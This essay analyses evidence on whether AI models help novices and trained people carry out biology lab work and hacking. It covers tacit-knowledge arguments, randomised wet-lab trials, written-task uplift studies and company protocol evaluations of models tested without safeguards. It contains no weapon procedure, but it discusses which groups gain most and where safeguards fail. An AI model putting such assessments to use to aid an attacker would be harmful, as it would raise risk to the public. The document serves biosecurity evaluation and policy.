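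In biology, people have moved some of the skill into kits, commercial services and videos. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that kits bring their own problems. Scientists who get stuck ask colleagues online, and a fix that worked in one laboratory may fail in another. She describes a Belgian researcher who spent about a year in New York mastering one apparently simple step but could not repeat it at home, perhaps because the water was different. Videos seem to help more. In a laboratory trial with 153 novices, participants with and without AI said YouTube was the most useful resource, according to the article *Bio hazards*. That weakens the idea that only a teacher in the room can pass on a skill. But both groups had YouTube, so its usefulness does not count as uplift from AI.

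### Can a novice use a chatbot's diagnosis?

Unlike a video, an AI model can examine a photograph of a learner's failed attempt, but sceptics doubt that this will be enough to teach practical skill. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that people without basic knowledge of a field cannot tell whether a model's advice is right, and that even perfect advice does not give them the manual skill to follow it.

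The first problem is more serious the longer a mistake goes unnoticed. If a culture is supposed to grow overnight and doesn't, the novice knows by morning and can ask again, so bad advice delays the work by only a day. It sets the novice back much further when the failure stays hidden. Aum's members could produce a tank full of liquid but had no easy way to see that it was harmless, and they continued despite the test they ran.

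In early 2024, the podcast's host asked Ben Ouagrham-Gormley about a machine that could look at a dish and judge whether the cells were healthy. Biologists say that cells "look happy" but find this judgement very hard to explain, and Ouagrham-Gormley doubted that a machine could make it. She was probably too pessimistic, given how well models have since done on the UK AI Security Institute's troubleshooting questions with photographs. But those questions came with suitable photographs, while a beginner has to know what to photograph and when.

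Models have also made mistakes that no human teacher would. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos in which a version of ChatGPT that could watch video repeatedly told novices to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers then switched to a different model and had fewer such problems. These errors are weak evidence that practical skill will remain a limit, since newer models may not make them.

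The physical part of the objection is likely to last longer. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery and says students sometimes need more than 50 attempts before they can move small amounts of liquid properly. A reader with laboratory experience called this exaggerated and said basic coordination and first-year university knowledge were enough for most of the work. Neither offers measurements. Even Olvera thinks the barrier is temporary, because laboratory robots will gradually take over the skilled movements, although today's robots still need experts to set them up for each new task.

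### The evidence on AI in 2024 and since

Sceptics could also point to the early experiments on AI itself. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024) reviewed them and found little support for the popular fears. Unlike the MIT classroom exercise, a RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100 included a group with only the internet, and neither found a statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" for an early model but did not publish enough detail to show whether it was more than chance. Several of the reviewers worked for AI companies, which had an interest in the answer, but their summary of these studies was fair.

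The RAND and OpenAI studies give the argument from practical skill less support than they first appear to, because they tested information and planning, and no participant had to carry out a plan in a laboratory. If a chatbot adds little to a plan, the likely reason is that the information was already online, which is a separate argument from the one about practical skill. Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that connected what people learned from a chatbot with the later steps of carrying out a plan, and they asked researchers to look at the whole process.

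The UK AI Security Institute's protocol study and Anthropic's later trials both found large gains on written planning tasks. Sceptics can therefore no longer rely on the claim that chatbots offer nothing beyond a search engine.

Researchers have also begun to study laboratory work directly, and this evidence supports the sceptics more strongly. In the Los Alamos pilot, ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day procedure. Three of the five with ChatGPT completed it on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Even if AI had made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded anyway, random assignment would have put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group about a quarter of the time. The much larger trial with 153 novices found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models.

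### What would count against this position

A failed programme shows that a task is difficult but doesn't prove it impossible. There are also very few failures to learn from, since Bleek knew of only two non-state attempts to make biological weapons and spread them through the air. Even if a lack of practical skill still stops most people, the danger can grow if AI helps even a few would-be attackers overcome that barrier.

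The position also risks becoming impossible to disprove. Whenever a novice succeeds with AI, a sceptic can say that the skill was never tacit. To avoid this, sceptics would have to name in advance the steps they think people can learn only by practice or from a teacher. Researchers could then give novices several months to attempt harmless versions of those steps, with no expert in the room. It would count against the sceptics' position if novices with AI succeeded almost as often as trained people and much more often than novices with the internet alone. If both groups of novices did well, practical skill would be a weaker barrier than the sceptics believe, but AI would not be the reason.

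A smaller effect could matter too. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley complains that people jump from assuming a new technology does nothing to assuming it does everything. She wants to know whether it helps by half a per cent or by ten per cent, which she accepts would be a lot.

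## The case that novices' learning is the wrong thing to watch

Researchers have mostly studied how much AI helps by testing novices. Some critics think this is a mistake because skill is becoming unnecessary, since AI can do the work for people who never learn how. Others object because they think skill still matters a great deal, and that people who already have some of it will become dangerous well before beginners do.

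### Ability without skill

In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (July 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that skill and ability were the same thing for most of human history. For example, someone who could set a broken bone had learned how. Computers separated the two by letting people use skill that someone else had put into a program, and he thinks AI is speeding up that separation.

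Schneier's main example is hacking. In 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. He thinks this was partly bravado, but hacking did take skill. The "script kiddies" who relied on tools other people had written understood very little, and as those tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew.

An ordinary hacking tool stops when it hits an error its author didn't plan for. An AI agent can read the error and try another approach, which used to take a skilled person. Schneier writes that today's models can increasingly act on their own "with only minimal prompting". If so, the attacker's learning curve hardly matters, because the attacker can stay a beginner while each new model does more of the work. The UK AI Security Institute's estimates of how fast models are improving at hacking would then be a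 better guide to the danger than a study of volunteers.

Schneier expects companies' safeguards to fail in the long run because people will share open models that have none. He also doubts that developers can remove the dangerous knowledge, since a model that can find flaws so they can be fixed can also find flaws to attack. He exaggerates when he calls the open models "just as good" as the leading closed ones, but they are only months behind on hacking tasks, so his conclusion is still largely right.

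One of Schneier's readers raised another objection, that the number of unskilled attackers is unimportant because a defence that stops one of them stops them all. Another reader replied that attacks exploit different weaknesses in different ways, so a fix for one is unlikely to stop the rest. The first reader's argument is reasonable for thousands of people running the same tool, but it applies less to agents that can change their approach when blocked.

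Outside computing, somebody still has to handle materials, so the argument depends on automated laboratories. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into a molecular biology experiment and run the instruments. In one demonstration, the system stored a digital message in DNA and read it back. The person making the request needs less practical skill, but other people built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and stepped in when equipment failed. AutoDNA's demonstrations did not involve living cells, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a two-armed robot with AI agents that grew cells about as well as people do by hand.

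An attacker would have to own such a laboratory or use someone else's, where the staff might notice. The user's skill is becoming unnecessary for some hacking tasks, but in biology the work has so far depended instead on the skill of the people who build and run the machines.

### Does long training restrain people?

Schneier adds a moral argument. Doctors know how to poison people and many virus researchers know how to make a weapon, yet murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare. He attributes this to their training, which takes years and "also instills a moral and ethical code". Someone who gets the ability from an AI model skips the training and the professional norms that might hold them back.

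Schneier's claim that training restrains people is plausible, but he gives no evidence for it. Few doctors commit murder, but few plumbers do either, because most people don't want to kill anyone. To show that training makes a difference, he would need to compare how often doctors and otherwise similar people commit murder, and even a lower rate among doctors could have other causes.

Selection and supervision may help explain why few trained experts commit mass murder. Amodei's virologist, with a stable personality and a promising career, may have been unlikely to do so even before training. A reader of Schneier's essay noted that teachers tend to fail students they consider dangerous, and mentioned a Dutch medical student whose teachers thought him unfit to be a doctor and delayed his diploma. He then killed neighbours and a professor, so his teachers had judged him correctly, but keeping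 him out of medicine did not stop him. The same reader pointed out that qualifying as a doctor or engineer takes years of self-discipline, which impulsive people often lack.

Trained people have also committed such crimes. The reader's example was Harold Shipman, a British family doctor who murdered many of his patients. Amodei names Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, and Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber". Kaczynski is a weaker counterexample because he trained in mathematics, which teaches neither bomb-making nor a professional code about bombs. Amodei also accepts, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that there is evidence many terrorists are "at least relatively well-educated". Training does not restrain everyone, though nobody can count the attacks it may have prevented.

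Schneier's warning doesn't depend entirely on his explanation. A model that supplies the ability without the training removes the protection that training provides, whether training improves people or only filters them. But if professionals are safe mainly because impulsive people give up, AI removes that barrier only where it shortens the work.

### Why trained people may become dangerous first

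Schneier concedes that all the models "do better in the hands of skilled attackers". The other group of critics considers this the main point. They expect AI to help people with some training before it helps beginners, because trained people have less left to learn.

The ten-step project from earlier shows how large the difference could be. Suppose the same AI model gives people an 80% chance of getting through each step they could not do alone. A beginner who needs help with all ten steps will finish about 11% of the time. A trained person who can already do eight of them reliably needs help with only two, and will finish 64% of the time.

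In practice, AI would probably be more useful to a trained person than to a novice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. It also predicts that experts in neighbouring fields will use AI to work in an unfamiliar one, while specialists will mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. If this is right, the people to watch most closely are those who have some of the necessary skill, because a specialist like Ivins already had most of it.

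In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the records of the laboratory trial with 153 novices and found that the mid-2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice. One step, choosing the right materials, takes no manual skill. Of the 60 novices with AI who got as far as requesting materials, 27 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. A trained biologist would probably have noticed some of these mistakes.

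However, Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes and coped much better with badly written questions. As models improve in this way, knowing what to ask and when to doubt the answer becomes less of an advantage. So trained people may become dangerous first but not stay far ahead of novices for long.

The expert-first view affects how regulators should interpret a trial in which novices fail. Its proponents regard success by novices as a late warning, because people with partial training may already have had useful help for some time. A company that tightened its safeguards only after a beginner succeeded would have acted too late to prevent that earlier help. Proponents add that past attackers were often not beginners, citing Aum Shinrikyo's trained scientists and Ivins.

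Anthropic's assessment of its model Mythos 5 fits this view. The company judged that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons but could, without safeguards, "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that governments may gain proportionally less because they start from a high level, but that a modest improvement could matter more in the hands of a group that already has specialists and equipment.

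There is little direct evidence. Trials with trained biologists have tested written plans and answers, but as of mid-2026 there appears to be no published trial of how much AI helps them in a wet lab. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes junior researchers who edited genes with the help of a system of AI agents. Junior researchers can also edit genes without AI, so their success doesn't show how much the system helped.

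A researcher who helped run the novice trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, called for pilot studies of expert uplift to begin immediately. Such studies are harder to run because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success is less clearly defined in new research than in an established procedure. The researcher also thought the novice trial was informative about other threats, partly because models' test scores in different fields tend to be highly correlated. That is a fair reason not to dismiss the trial, but test scores measure what models know, so they don't address the expert-first argument about what different people can do with the same answer.

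Experts also differ from one another far more than novices do. A newly qualified scientist and a laboratory head with twenty years' experience might both count as experts, so in a small trial chance could put most of the experienced people in one group. Researchers could reduce this problem with a crossover design, which compares each expert's results on two similar tasks, one done with AI and one without. Half the experts would start with AI. This design has a drawback, especially for studying learning, because people who use AI first may remember what they learned from it and do better on the unaided task, which would make the uplift look too small.

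### Counting novices and trained people

The usual reply to the expert-first argument is that novices far outnumber experts, so AI's total effect on novices could be larger even if it helps each of them very little. In an invented example, a country has 100 million adults, and one person in a million in every group wants to cause mass death.

| Group | People | Number with the motive | Chance of success without AI | Chance with AI | Expected extra successes |
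|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 10,000 | 0.01 | 20% | 50% | 0.003 |
| Some relevant training | 1 million | 1 | 1% | 6% | 0.05 |
| Novices | about 99 million | 99 | 0% | 0.1% | 0.099 |

Although specialists gain the most individually, they add the least to the total. Novices gain a tenth of a percentage point, or one person in 1,000, and add about twice as much as people with some training. If AI enabled only about one novice in 2,000, these two groups would add the same amount. At one in 10,000, novices would add only a fifth as much as people with some training.

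Gains this small are even harder to detect in a trial than the one-in-a-hundred effect considered earlier, so the numbers reply depends on a quantity that researchers can't measure directly. The expert-first argument is easier to test, because a trial with several hundred people would detect a gain of several percentage points.

The result also depends on motive. If people with some training were only a tenth as likely as novices to want mass death, as Amodei's argument about careers might suggest, novices would add about twenty times as much as the trained group. If trained people were twice as likely as novices to want it, the two groups would add about the same amount. Amodei's remark about well-educated terrorists makes it hard to rule out either.

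The middle row, people who are neither novices nor experts, may matter more than the usual contrast between those two groups suggests. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022 alone. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, whereas expert judgement takes years. They also argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only the basic skills. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would dispute their claim about the simplest route. Still, the middle group is large, and wet-lab trials have hardly studied it.

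The two arguments partly concern different stages of AI development. A model released this year might help biology graduates but not beginners, in which case all the added risk would come from the graduates. A later model that helped one beginner in 1,000 could make beginners the larger source of added risk. Testing trained people gives the earlier warning, even if beginners eventually account for more of the harm.

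### What each view predicts

An experiment could distinguish between these views by giving novices, biology graduates and specialists the same harmless project, with and without AI, and also letting the AI attempt it alone with whatever tools it can operate. If skill is becoming unnecessary, the groups with AI and the AI alone should all do about equally well. If trained people benefit first, the graduates should gain much more than the novices, and their advantage should be largest where the model gives wrong or incomplete advice. The view that AI speeds up learning predicts that novices who practise with AI will improve faster and keep some of the improvement without it. Sceptics who stress practical skill expect novices to catch up on written plans but keep failing at lab work.

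The views also differ about what should happen outside experiments. Schneier's argument implies that attacks could increase within weeks of a capable open-weight agent's release, since nobody has to practise first. It also implies that many of the attackers would be unable to explain what their software had done. On the expert-first view, the earliest serious plots that depend on AI should come from people with a relevant degree or job who were missing one or two steps. Trained people planned such attacks before AI existed, so another plot by a biologist would not confirm this view by itself. Investigators would need records of the biologist's conversations with the AI to see whether it had supplied a step the biologist could not do alone.

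## Does good advice become laboratory skill? The biology trials

The closest tests of these positions on people have been in biology. In 2025 two teams studied novices who used much the same AI models. One team gave its novices questions and design tasks at a computer, and AI helped them a great deal. The other gave its novices laboratory work, and AI made much less difference.

### Advice on paper

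The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released in 2025, consists of questions about solving practical problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of specialists on it. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, the leading model answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions within their own specialties.

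The virologists scored so low partly because of the marking. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies every true one. Suppose a question has five statements and people judge each independently. Someone who judges 74% of statements correctly will get about 22% of questions right, and someone who judges 85% correctly will get about 44%. So a model can score twice as high as a virologist while being only moderately better at judging each statement. The strict marking is still reasonable, since one wrong judgement can ruin an experiment.

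Models have improved since then. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on a slightly updated version of the test, according to its *System Card* (2026), the safety report Anthropic published with the model. Models can clearly give good advice, but the test doesn't measure whether a beginner can get that advice out of a model or use it.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in February 2026, the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and university researchers gave this test and seven other sets of tasks to people with little or no experience of biology experiments. Ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months, using the internet alone for some tasks and the internet plus AI for others. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically attempted one coding task each, either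 with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17% with AI, more than tripling. The headline figure of 4.16 times, with a margin of error from 2.63 to 6.87, is a ratio of odds, which makes the change look larger than it was. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, while novices with only the internet scored 5.1%, not far above the 3% that guessing would produce on a question with five statements.

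With AI, the novices outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The exception was molecular biology. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the result doesn't show that a novice with AI would match an expert with AI. The written results also depend on only ten novices, and some people in the study had evaluated AI models before, which probably made them better than average at using one.

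On most of the tests, AI models working alone scored even higher than novices using AI. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 49% and the novices 25%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. But a few participants had found questions from that exam published in full online, so this result is weak evidence that the novices added anything to what the models could do alone.

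About 83% of the participants with AI tried to check what it told them, and those who deferred to it more tended to score higher. Many would probably have done better by copying the model's answer. This is an almost pure case of substitution, which is possible because the task's product is text, and a model can produce that by itself.

AI gave no uplift on one long virology task, where participants scored 58% without it and 53% with it. The researchers had given everyone the published paper behind the task, and they suspect this removed AI's advantage because nobody had to find the paper. That explanation isn't certain, since the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. If it is right, much of AI's help on the other tasks came from finding and connecting information.

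Participants were also far too confident. When people with AI reported 100% confidence, they were correct about 45% of the time. That was better than the 35% for people without AI, but each confident mistake in a laboratory can waste days of work.

### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how novices perform when they do the laboratory work themselves. Rodriguez and colleagues later reviewed the trial's records. In the summer of 2025, 153 people came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 sessions of four hours each over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates and about half studied a biological subject, but nobody had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques.

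Researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, without the safety classifiers that block dangerous biology questions. Both groups first had four hours of training in using AI.

The researchers deliberately gave little other help. Each task came with a goal but no method, and participants had to work out how to use the equipment and pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked, but they couldn't study at home or ask anyone for advice. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet group, but four people in it reported using AI occasionally. Leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

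The trial had five tasks. Participants began with a warm-up, measuring out tiny volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these three resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The fifth task was measuring an amount of RNA. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, published the success rate for each task.

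| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five who had only the internet. Hong and colleagues had chosen this as their main measure before the trial started, and AI made no detectable difference to it.

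The clearest gain was in growing cells. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a lead this large for the AI group about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the other group, a wider and statistically significant gap. Excluding people after random assignment can bias a comparison, but this analysis excluded 13 from one group and 12 from the other, so uneven losses are unlikely to explain the result. A greater concern is that the researchers tested many outcomes without adjusting for how many they tested, since a few will look significant by luck.

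The six-day difference is the closest the trial comes to a learning curve. It measures how much earlier people succeeded, but not how many hours of practice they saved, because participants worked on several tasks in parallel. Participants with AI had it until the end, so it isn't clear how much of the gain they would have kept without it.

More than half of the novices grew cells with only the internet to help them, even though the task depends on keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills biologists have traditionally learned from a mentor. For this task at least, tacit knowledge was less of a barrier than sceptics had supposed, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI.

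Assembling DNA went much worse. Only about one person in six succeeded, with or without AI, and the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner, but got it right about as often as people without it. AI seems to have helped most with a task that requires practised manual skill and least with one that depended heavily on correct information, which is nearly the opposite of what the tacit knowledge argument would lead us to expect. Part of the failure may be temporary, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the important mistakes.

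Even people who didn't finish tended to get further with AI. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed the step. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so one early lead is counted repeatedly. In a statistical analysis that accounted for the order of the steps, the estimated probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

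The researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The pooled estimate suggests a benefit where the main measure did not, because it includes tasks such as growing cells, at which many more people succeeded. But the range includes 1, which would mean no benefit, and the researchers added this analysis because so few people had completed the core tasks. A modest benefit is therefore only a best guess from this trial.

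Between the second week and the eighth, participants who had AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The AI group used the models more often than any one website but, like the internet group, found YouTube more helpful. Heavier users of AI did no better at growing cells, perhaps because some people turn to a chatbot when they are stuck. In the UK AI Security Institute's laboratory studies, however, heavier users were more likely to succeed.

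### How large an effect could the trial have found?

A trial in which only nine people finish the core tasks can easily miss a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the 77 forecasters surveyed expected 12% and 27%.

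A standard approximation shows what the low success rate did to the trial. Let p₁ be the success rate with the internet only, p₂ the rate with AI and n the number of people in each group. The smallest improvement that the trial could reliably detect satisfies

p₂ − p₁ = 2.49 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

The square root is the standard error, the typical amount by which chance alone changes the difference between two groups. The multiplier 2.49 is the sum of two standard values, 1.645 and 0.84. Using 1.645 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% in a test for improvement only, such as this one. Adding 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

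With p₁ at 0.066 and n at 76, a p₂ of 0.20 gives a standard error of √[(0.062 + 0.160) / 76], or 0.054. Multiplying by 2.49 gives 0.134, which matches the gap between p₁ and p₂. So AI would have had to roughly triple the success rate, from 6.6% to about 20%, for the trial to detect the effect reliably.

The trial could easily have missed smaller benefits. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

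The trial bears on Amodei's estimate, also about models from mid-2025, that AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success. For the core tasks, the trial's 95% range runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.62 times that rate. A tripling is just outside this range, but a doubling is well inside it. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect on novices, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

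The 6% figure is also not an estimate of how many beginners could make a virus. The participants had a fully equipped and stocked laboratory, and they did each task separately. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and combine the tasks into one project, but could take longer than eight weeks, read at home and ask other people for help.

The earlier pilot at Los Alamos looked more favourable to AI. On the first attempt, three people succeeded in the AI group and one in the internet group. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* gives totals of four and three after a second attempt, but it describes only one additional success in the internet group, which would make that group's total two. With ten people in the pilot, a difference of one success changes the gap from 20 percentage points to 40.

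An expert also helped whenever a participant in the pilot got stuck, sometimes by suggesting a better question for the chatbot. The researchers wanted everyone to get as far as possible, and helping is a sensible way to learn where people have trouble, but it makes the pilot a poor measure of how far a novice gets alone. The researchers concluded that their procedure was too easy to show uplift clearly, although the expert's help may be one reason it looked easy. Participants also complained that the model's long answers slowed them down.

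### Why there is no repeat with 2026 models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 153-person trial with 2026 models. Active Site has committed to repeating it. Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, proposed on METR's website that researchers run such studies about every six months. On that schedule, at least one more should have finished by now.

Part of the difficulty is that an AI company often has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while a rigorous trial can take many weeks to run and far longer to prepare. Four new frontier models came out during this trial. Righetti therefore suggests relying on quicker written tests for releases between trials, and running trials regularly to check whether those tests are still a good guide.

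That plan assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial gives a worrying result. If people have already downloaded an open-weight model, a result that arrives six months later is too late for that.

Righetti thinks the main barrier is a shortage of capable staff, especially people who can run the operation, and that money matters less. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with estimates of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another biology test, LAB-Bench. It also took the full attention of four people for more than a year. Most of the costs are fixed, so testing one more model with participants already in the trial is fairly cheap.

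Righetti also cautions that a trial could underestimate how much AI can help people outside it. The results depend on participants' ability to get help from the model as well as on the model itself, and many participants may have been slow to learn how. About 40% of those with AI never uploaded a photograph, although the models could examine one. But uploading photographs did not predict success at growing cells, so there is little sign that failing to do so held people back. People may also build better tools around a model in the months after its release.

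One lasting benefit of the trial is a baseline for how many novices can do such work with the internet alone, which experts had disagreed about. Righetti suggests that this baseline would make future results easier to interpret, and gives an uplift of 15 percentage points as an example. That would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 22%, a difference that a trial of the same size could probably detect.

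Righetti adds that companies should have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed, because safeguards take months to develop. Anthropic did something like this in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop weapons. That standard requires much less evidence than showing that the model does help them.

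### Company trials with trained biologists

Few AI companies publish trials with people. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, credited only Anthropic with one. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the internet alone and some with a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute seems not to have counted OpenAI's 2024 study with 100 people, which tested a much older model.

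Anthropic later moved from testing general plans to testing detailed laboratory protocols. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write instructions for a demanding virology procedure. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
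|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone, as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a group of six with only the internet. But the best protocol contained two critical failures, and Anthropic had said in advance that it would consider an average below 1.8 critical failures notable. Somebody following a typical protocol from the Mythos Preview group would have had to find and correct about four fatal mistakes, probably over several failed attempts.

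Results can also vary considerably between small trials. Biologists using Opus 4.6 did worse than an earlier group using the older Opus 4.5, although the earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. The biologists again seem to have added little, since the model working alone made about as few critical failures as they did with its help. Anthropic warned that a large gap would remain between protocol and execution "even with a perfect-scoring protocol", because the procedure is difficult for experts too.

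In a separate exercise, Anthropic asked more than a dozen specialists to judge Mythos Preview. Several independently concluded that it helps people most with the subjects they know least. One of them suggested that it may only seem that way because people have trouble recognising errors outside their own field. Both could be true, and if so, users will tend to overrate the help where they most need to check it.

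By September 2026 the company was testing Claude Mythos 5.1. Biology specialists gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Those who had also tested the earlier Mythos 5 rated the new model the same or lower. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it zero. These ratings are useful, but they record impressions of the model's answers and don't measure how much more a person would get done.

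Anthropic also reports an exercise in protecting crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. Five biologists, two of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with someone skilled at using AI, and each pair had 16 hours to write a research plan. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which team had written which plan, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

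This supports the prediction that AI will help trained people work in neighbouring fields. However, there was no group without AI, so the generalists might have done nearly as well by reading the literature. Seven of the nine participants asked thought the task was impossible without the model, but they had not tried it that way.

The specialists kept a small advantage because they noticed technical problems that the model had missed. Anthropic saw the same thing in its other tests of Mythos 5.1, where the model sometimes got quantities wrong by a factor of ten or presented guesses as figures. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them into their plans, and a novice in a laboratory is among the least able to catch them.

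Outside testers reached a similar view of a rival model. In the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio's own biologists found that OpenAI's model gave "meaningful expert uplift" on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, though it still needed human input. They also had no comparison group. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urged Anthropic to run larger tests with people and commission independent risk assessments. This is reasonable because conclusions about powerful models depend on five biologists in one exercise and a dozen in another.

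All of these exercises ended with a document or a rating, so none of them fills the gap in laboratory evidence on trained people.

### Why paper and bench differ

Part of the gap comes from the units, because the study of written tasks reports an odds ratio of 4.16, while Hong and colleagues report ratios of success rates. Converted to odds ratios, the laboratory results are about 1.8 for growing cells and about 0.8 for all three core tasks. The conversion narrows the gap a little for growing cells but doesn't close it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing such different studies directly, and the tasks differed in much more than their setting. Weaker models don't explain the gap, though, because both studies used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.

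A more important reason is that people learn from the laboratory work itself. Someone whose cells die overnight finds out that something went wrong and can try again, with or without AI. Both groups had many chances to learn this way over eight weeks. On the written tasks, people with only the internet got no sign that an answer was wrong, and their scores hardly improved with more time, while the scores of people with AI rose on most tests. If this explanation is right, AI should help most with steps where failure stays hidden, provided that a novice knows to ask.

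Novices in a laboratory also have to frame their own questions, whereas test questions are written by experts who include the right technical terms and the relevant facts. The study of written tasks avoided some of this difficulty too, because its novices could give the model the question exactly as they had received it.

A single mistake also does more damage in laboratory work than on most tests. This probably explains much of what happened with DNA assembly, where one wrong choice of material could ruin an otherwise careful attempt.

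Finally, participants may have lacked the physical skill that sceptics emphasise. Hong and colleagues think demonstration may teach sterile technique and the look of healthy cells better than text, and the popularity of YouTube fits that view. But the trial can't show how much of the failure was due to poor physical skill and how much to poor advice, because no group had advice that was known to be good.

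### A trial that would settle it

Researchers could easily add the missing comparison by repeating the trial with harmless tasks and four groups. Two groups would have only the internet, and two would have the internet and a current AI model. One of each pair would also get complete written instructions that experts had tested in the same laboratory with the same equipment.

The trial would need far fewer people to detect a doubling in success if the tasks were easier. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% with the same reliability as before would take about 250 people in each group. If 30% of the internet group could complete a task, about 31 people in each group would be enough to detect a doubling to 60%. The Los Alamos researchers instead recommend a task that almost nobody can finish without AI, to leave plenty of room for improvement. To get round this conflict, they also suggest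 having each participant attempt every stage, starting from good material even after failing the stage before. The whole project could then be very hard while some of its stages were only moderately hard.

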